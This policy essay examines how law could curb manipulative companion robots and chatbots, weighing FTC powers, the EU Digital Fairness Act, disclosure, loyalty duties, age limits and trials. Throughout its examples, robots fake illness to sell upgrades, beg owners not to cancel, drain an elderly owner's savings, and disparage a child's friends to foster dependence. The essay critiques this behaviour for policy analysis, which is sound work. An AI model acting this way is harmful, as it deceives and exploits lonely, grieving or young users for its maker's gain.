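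ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that protection should start with parents, because parental controls can suit different families better than a ban. But parents don't always know how much their children use AI. Galissaire reports a survey in which 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26%. Among users of that age, 14% said they confided in it. Parents may know more about their children's use of robots, since a robot in the living room is harder to overlook than an app on a phone.

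Others think the law should protect adults as well as children. Henry, for example, was 79 when he lost most of his savings to his companion robot. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found documented emotional harms among both adults and minors, and an article in Just Security argues that the law should treat emotional dependency as a risk at every age.

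Market pressure may make these problems worse. *Addictive by Design?* (Steigman, 2026) describes research by Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who argues that the pursuit of profit leads companies to trap vulnerable users. Gordon-Tapiero wants courts to treat harmful companion designs as product defects, so that developers are liable for them.

Suppose two companies rent out robots for €20 a month, and the robots are identical except that the second company's pleads with owners not to cancel. Owners keep the first company's robot for 12 months on average and the second's for 15. The second company earns €300 per owner instead of €240, and can spend the difference on advertising or lower prices. The first company may feel it has to copy the pleading to survive. A law that binds both companies would remove that pressure.

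However, subscriptions also reward companies for making robots that people enjoy, and we can't tell from a longer subscription why the owner stayed. Companies can resist the pressure, as the wellbeing app Flourish did by never trying to stop users from leaving. So the argument is a good reason to ban the pleading, but not to limit how likeable a robot can be.

### Hartzog's proposal

Hartzog wants the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, to take the lead on consumer robots. The FTC already has the power to stop "unfair or deceptive" trade practices. To show why it should pay attention to robots, he imagines a future version of Rocco, his family's robot vacuum cleaner. This Rocco has a cute face, asks everyone how they are feeling and jokes that its job "sucks". After years, it starts to splutter, looks up at Hartzog and tells him it will die unless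 he buys a software upgrade.

Under FTC policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to their detriment, about something that matters to their decision. If Rocco would keep cleaning perfectly well without the upgrade, its plea probably meets this test. The FTC has dealt with more unusual cases, and once accused Campbell's of putting marbles in a bowl of soup to make it look as if it had more vegetables.

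The case is harder if Rocco really needs the upgrade and asks for it in a pitiful voice. Only the suffering is fake, and most adults know that. The FTC could still call the practice unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits don't outweigh it. The FTC's examples of unfair practices include sellers who take a home appliance apart for "inspection" and refuse to reassemble it until the owner signs a service contract. Rocco's pitiful voice puts much less pressure on its owner than those sellers do.

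The FTC has also traditionally held that emotional harm doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair. A robot that made a widower miserable without costing him money might therefore not count as unfair, although Hartzog points to a 2014 case in which a federal judge was open to counting harm that isn't financial. He admits that nudging by robots is the "murkiest" area for the FTC, because it is hard to spot when a company is exploiting an attachment and even harder to write a consistent rule against it.

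In one respect, his approach reaches further than the EU's ban on manipulative AI. The FTC can treat a small harm to a large number of people as substantial, so it could act against shop robots whose jokes cost many customers a euro each.

Kaminski (2015), in *Who Regulates the Robots?*, praises Hartzog's guide to what the FTC can do but thinks robots will need many regulators and that naming one as the best could be counterproductive. Their disagreement is fairly small, because Hartzog also wants the FTC to cooperate with other agencies. The FTC would have to cooperate, because it has no authority over non-profit organisations. If a charity's care home used a robot to coax donations out of residents, another regulator would have to act.

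It may also be hard to establish what a reasonable buyer expects from a robot. *Promises, Promises* (Gunawan, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025), which Hartzog co-wrote, found that social robots vary widely in how they communicate their intelligent features, and that consumers have very different ideas of what the robots can do.

### Why not regulate?

Adults are entitled to choose their own company, even if others find the choice sad. Fraser and colleagues reject the stereotype of companion users as socially deficient. They report that loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use, and that companions often add to human relationships rather than replace them. If a woman of 50 enjoys her robot's jokes every evening, a regulator doesn't need to steer her towards human company.

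Choosing a companion, though, doesn't mean agreeing to everything its maker does with it. If the law stopped the woman's robot from faking illness to sell upgrades, she would still have its jokes. Rules that limit affection itself, such as a compulsory cap on emotional conversation for adults, are much harder to justify because they would take away something she wanted.

Regulation could also hurt lonely people. In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys note reports that the chatbots help with loneliness and mental health. Asia Times describes a 2025 study of Chinese users in which frequent users were less lonely and had better well-being, but were also more dependent. The dependence did not cancel out the benefits. If that is right, a law that prevented all dependence might leave some people worse off.

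The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, points to growing evidence that emotionally expressive conversations with chatbots, especially personal ones, can instead increase loneliness and reduce time with other people. Both findings could be true, since the same companion might comfort a housebound widower and keep a shy student in her room. That is a reason to regulate what companies do to keep people attached, without restricting ordinary warmth.

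Some think existing consumer law is enough. Hartzog considered the FTC's framework robust enough to protect people who buy and use robots, so he proposed applying it instead of writing a new law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the European Commission's 2024 review found consumer law still fit for purpose in principle but becoming less effective against dark patterns and addictive design. The consumer organisation BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) calls the AI Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependency "feeble".

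The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would also count people as vulnerable because of "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair their judgement, which might cover a recent bereavement. But a robot's face and voice may not count as an "online interface", and consumer law offers little help against a care robot that isn't selling anything.

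Critics can also object that manipulation has no agreed definition. Philosophers disagree about whether Janice's father manipulated her, and a company that faces a fine needs a clearer answer than they can give. The company might remove even the grapefruit joke, because its lawyers can't be sure the joke is legal.

American legislators faced a similar problem in 1914, when deciding how to ban unfair competition. They warned, in a congressional report that Hartzog quotes, that "there is no limit to human inventiveness in this field", so any list of unfair practices would soon be out of date. Congress chose a general term and left the FTC and the courts to work out its meaning case by case. The Digital Fairness Act would combine a general ban with a blacklist of specific designs, which the Commission could extend. The general ban would cover tricks that nobody has thought of yet, and companies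 would know from the blacklist which designs to avoid. But they would have to guess whether the general ban covered any other design, and could be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover if they guessed wrong.

In the United States, companies may argue that restricting what their robots say violates their right to free speech. They could also object to compulsory notices. Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group* reports that the trade group NetChoice is challenging a Minnesota law that makes social media companies display mental health warnings, arguing that it turns the companies into "mouthpieces" for the state.

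Courts have not always accepted such arguments. In August 2026, a California judge refused to block a law on addictive feeds, ruling that personalised feeds for minors are a "mirror" of the users' own interests and not free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Masnick and Gellis, who cover NetChoice's cases for the blog Techdirt, report that a federal appeals court also sided with Ohio over its limits on social media for minors, a ruling Masnick attributes to "moral panic".

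Neither case was about robots, and a joke is more obviously speech than the order of posts in a feed. False claims made to sell something have little constitutional protection, so a rule against Rocco's dying plea would probably survive a constitutional challenge. A ban on robots flattering teenagers would be easier to challenge.

The case for regulation is weakest in its evidence. None of the experiments on robots' jokes clearly showed that the jokes changed people's choices, and few studies of any kind followed people at home for months. The worst reported harms involve chatbots, and Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are rare and don't establish that companions generally cause such harm.

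They nevertheless want legislators to act while companion chatbots are still new, because products are harder to change once companies and users rely on them. That reasoning could justify regulating almost any new product. It works best for rules that cost little and are easy to repeal, or that would produce the missing evidence, such as a duty to test robots and publish the results.

### What could a law require?

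The main options would stop different things, and each has a cost.

| Rule | What it would stop | What it would cost or miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden sponsorship, and false beliefs about what the robot is | Does little against pressure or distraction |
| Bans on specific tactics | Fake illness, guilt at goodbyes, jokes that cover a price | Companies can invent tactics that aren't on the list |
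| Limits on commercial use of affection | A companion recommending its maker's coffee | Robots may become more expensive |
| Duty of loyalty to the user | Anything that puts the company's interests ahead of the user's | Companies can't be sure in advance what it forbids |
| User controls | Unwanted jokes, praise or emotional displays | Many people never change the settings |
| Age limits | Children's exposure to companion robots | Children lose the benefits, and adults may have to prove their age |
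| Testing before sale | Harmful designs that show up in a trial | Expensive for small companies, and misses slow harms |

Disclosure is the cheapest option, but it can backfire. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, knowing that a system is artificial can make people trust it and confide in it more, particularly if they are socially anxious. Hartzog suggests that a robot could make the disclosure itself when it matters. For example, just before recommending a coffee, a companion robot could state that its maker sells it. That would be more useful than a notice in the box, though the owner might still buy the coffee to please the robot.

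Limits on commercial use would deal with that problem by forbidding the recommendation. A company that earned €5 a month from each owner through such recommendations might then raise a €20 subscription to €25. Some owners would gladly pay this for a companion that never tries to sell them anything, but others might no longer be able to afford one. The case for a limit is stronger with children. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Curtis and Schiff, would ban advertising targeted at children.

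A duty of loyalty would let companies choose their methods as long as they didn't put their own interests first. The Tech Policy Press article credits the law professor Gaia Bernstein with proposing one for AI companies, including a duty to prevent harmful dependencies. Fraser and colleagues favour a similarly open-ended duty of care. Hartzog describes a partial model in American financial law, which forbids companies to take unreasonable advantage of a customer who reasonably relies on them to act in the customer's interests. Companies that market robots as friends invite that kind of reliance. But it isn't always clear who the company owes loyalty to. If Margaret's daughter pays for the care robot and wants a report on every missed exercise, Margaret may well not want the robot to tell her.

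User controls suit people who know what bothers them. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Digital Fairness Act* that the proposed act would add an off switch for addictive features. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. Regulators could partly address this objection by requiring companies to ship robots with the riskiest features turned off.

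Age limits work only if they cover the right products. Members of the European Parliament have proposed a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents agree, according to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. The British government plans to keep under-18s away from "romantic companion" chatbots. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, argues that this overlooks how teenagers use chatbots, because they mostly use ChatGPT, and use it as a confidant. A limit on "companion robots" could fail in the same way if children confided in a robot sold as a homework tutor. California has also enacted a limit on the length of minors' chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. A time limit is easy to check, but it does not stop a robot from making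 a child feel guilty, which can take only seconds.

Testing a robot's effect on people is better than guessing it from the robot's design. The SAFE KIDS Act would require independent audits. But a single test before sale isn't enough, because a software update could change the robot's personality soon afterwards.

A short list of banned tactics would probably prevent most of the harm from shop robots, since customers meet them briefly and the worst tricks are easy to describe. A list would work less well for companion robots, which can influence their owners through thousands of small remarks. For these robots, a duty of loyalty seems justified despite its uncertainty, at least where the company also sells things through the robot.

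### When does a child's attachment become dependence?

Nine-year-old Nora tells her companion robot on Monday that her friend Mia wouldn't sit with her at lunch. The robot remembers this and could respond in several ways when Nora comes home on Tuesday. The table shows how three possible laws might treat each response.

| What the robot says on Tuesday | Ban on using earlier conversations | Ban on listed tactics | Ban on designs likely to create dependence |
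|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you sit with Mia today?" | Banned | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| "Have you told your dad about Mia?" | Banned, unless it is a safety matter | Allowed | Allowed |
| "I missed you. I'm always here for you." | Probably allowed | Depends on the list | Depends on how often it says this and what else it does |
| "Mia isn't a real friend like me." | Banned | Banned | Banned |

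The ban on memory, which resembles the default in the proposed EU KIDS Act, blocks the two remarks that a kind aunt might make. It probably allows the third, which isn't about Nora's day and may make her more attached to the robot than the other two would.

Roeingh describes a similar companion, which remembers that a child was lonely, says it missed them, promises always to be there and encourages them to come back whenever they feel misunderstood. None of these remarks looks harmful alone, but over several months the child might come to rely on the companion instead of on people.

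How a child behaves when the robot is away is a better sign of dependence than how many hours she spends with it. If Nora breaks her leg and talks to the robot for five hours a day until she can go back to school, she may just be bored. Another child might use a robot for ten minutes a day but be unable to sleep unless it says goodnight. If the robot is away for repair and Nora misses it but plays with her brother, she is attached to it. If she refuses to go to a birthday party because the robot can't come, she may be dependent on it.

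In *The Law of Attachment*, the law professor Clare Huntington argues that family law should guide the regulation of AI companions. Family law intervenes when a relationship harms a child. It doesn't treat a child's love for her grandmother as a problem, however strong that love is. A law on robots could likewise apply only when Nora's robot is harming her sleep, schoolwork or friendships, however fond of it she is.

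But the company has to design the robot before it knows anything about Nora, and Roeingh notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. One answer is to monitor each user. China's draft rules on services that imitate human personality required providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and to intervene in extreme cases, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Monitoring could reveal a problem that testing had missed. However, the company would then have a continually updated estimate of how much a nine-year-old depends on its product, and could use it to increase sales.

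Trials would be less intrusive, but an average can hide the children who are harmed most. Suppose 200 children try the robot for three months. Of these, 190 spend half an hour more each week with friends, perhaps because the robot suggests inviting them over, while the other ten spend six hours less. On average, the children gain about ten minutes a week with friends, so the robot seems to pass, even though ten children have largely stopped seeing theirs. A law should therefore make companies report the worst results as well as the average. Companies would also need a comparison group, since some children lose touch with friends without a robot.

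Legislators could combine a list of banned remarks with trials of the robots. The list would cover remarks that are wrong to make to any child, such as belittling her friends, begging her not to leave, or offering affection in return for a purchase. Roeingh points out that such systems can be agreeable because of how companies train the underlying model, which the KIDS Act does not expressly address, so the ban should apply whatever causes the robot to make these remarks. Memory and ordinary warmth would stay legal, but companies would have to check in the trials for children who withdraw from other people or can't stop using the robot, and change the design if they find any.

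Under such a law, Nora's robot could ask about Mia but couldn't compete with her. "I missed you" would still be hard to judge. It is a pleasantry after a school trip, but a child with no friends who hears it every afternoon may start hurrying home for it. Legislators can't settle in advance whether the phrase is harmless, so somebody would have to study how it affected the children who heard it.
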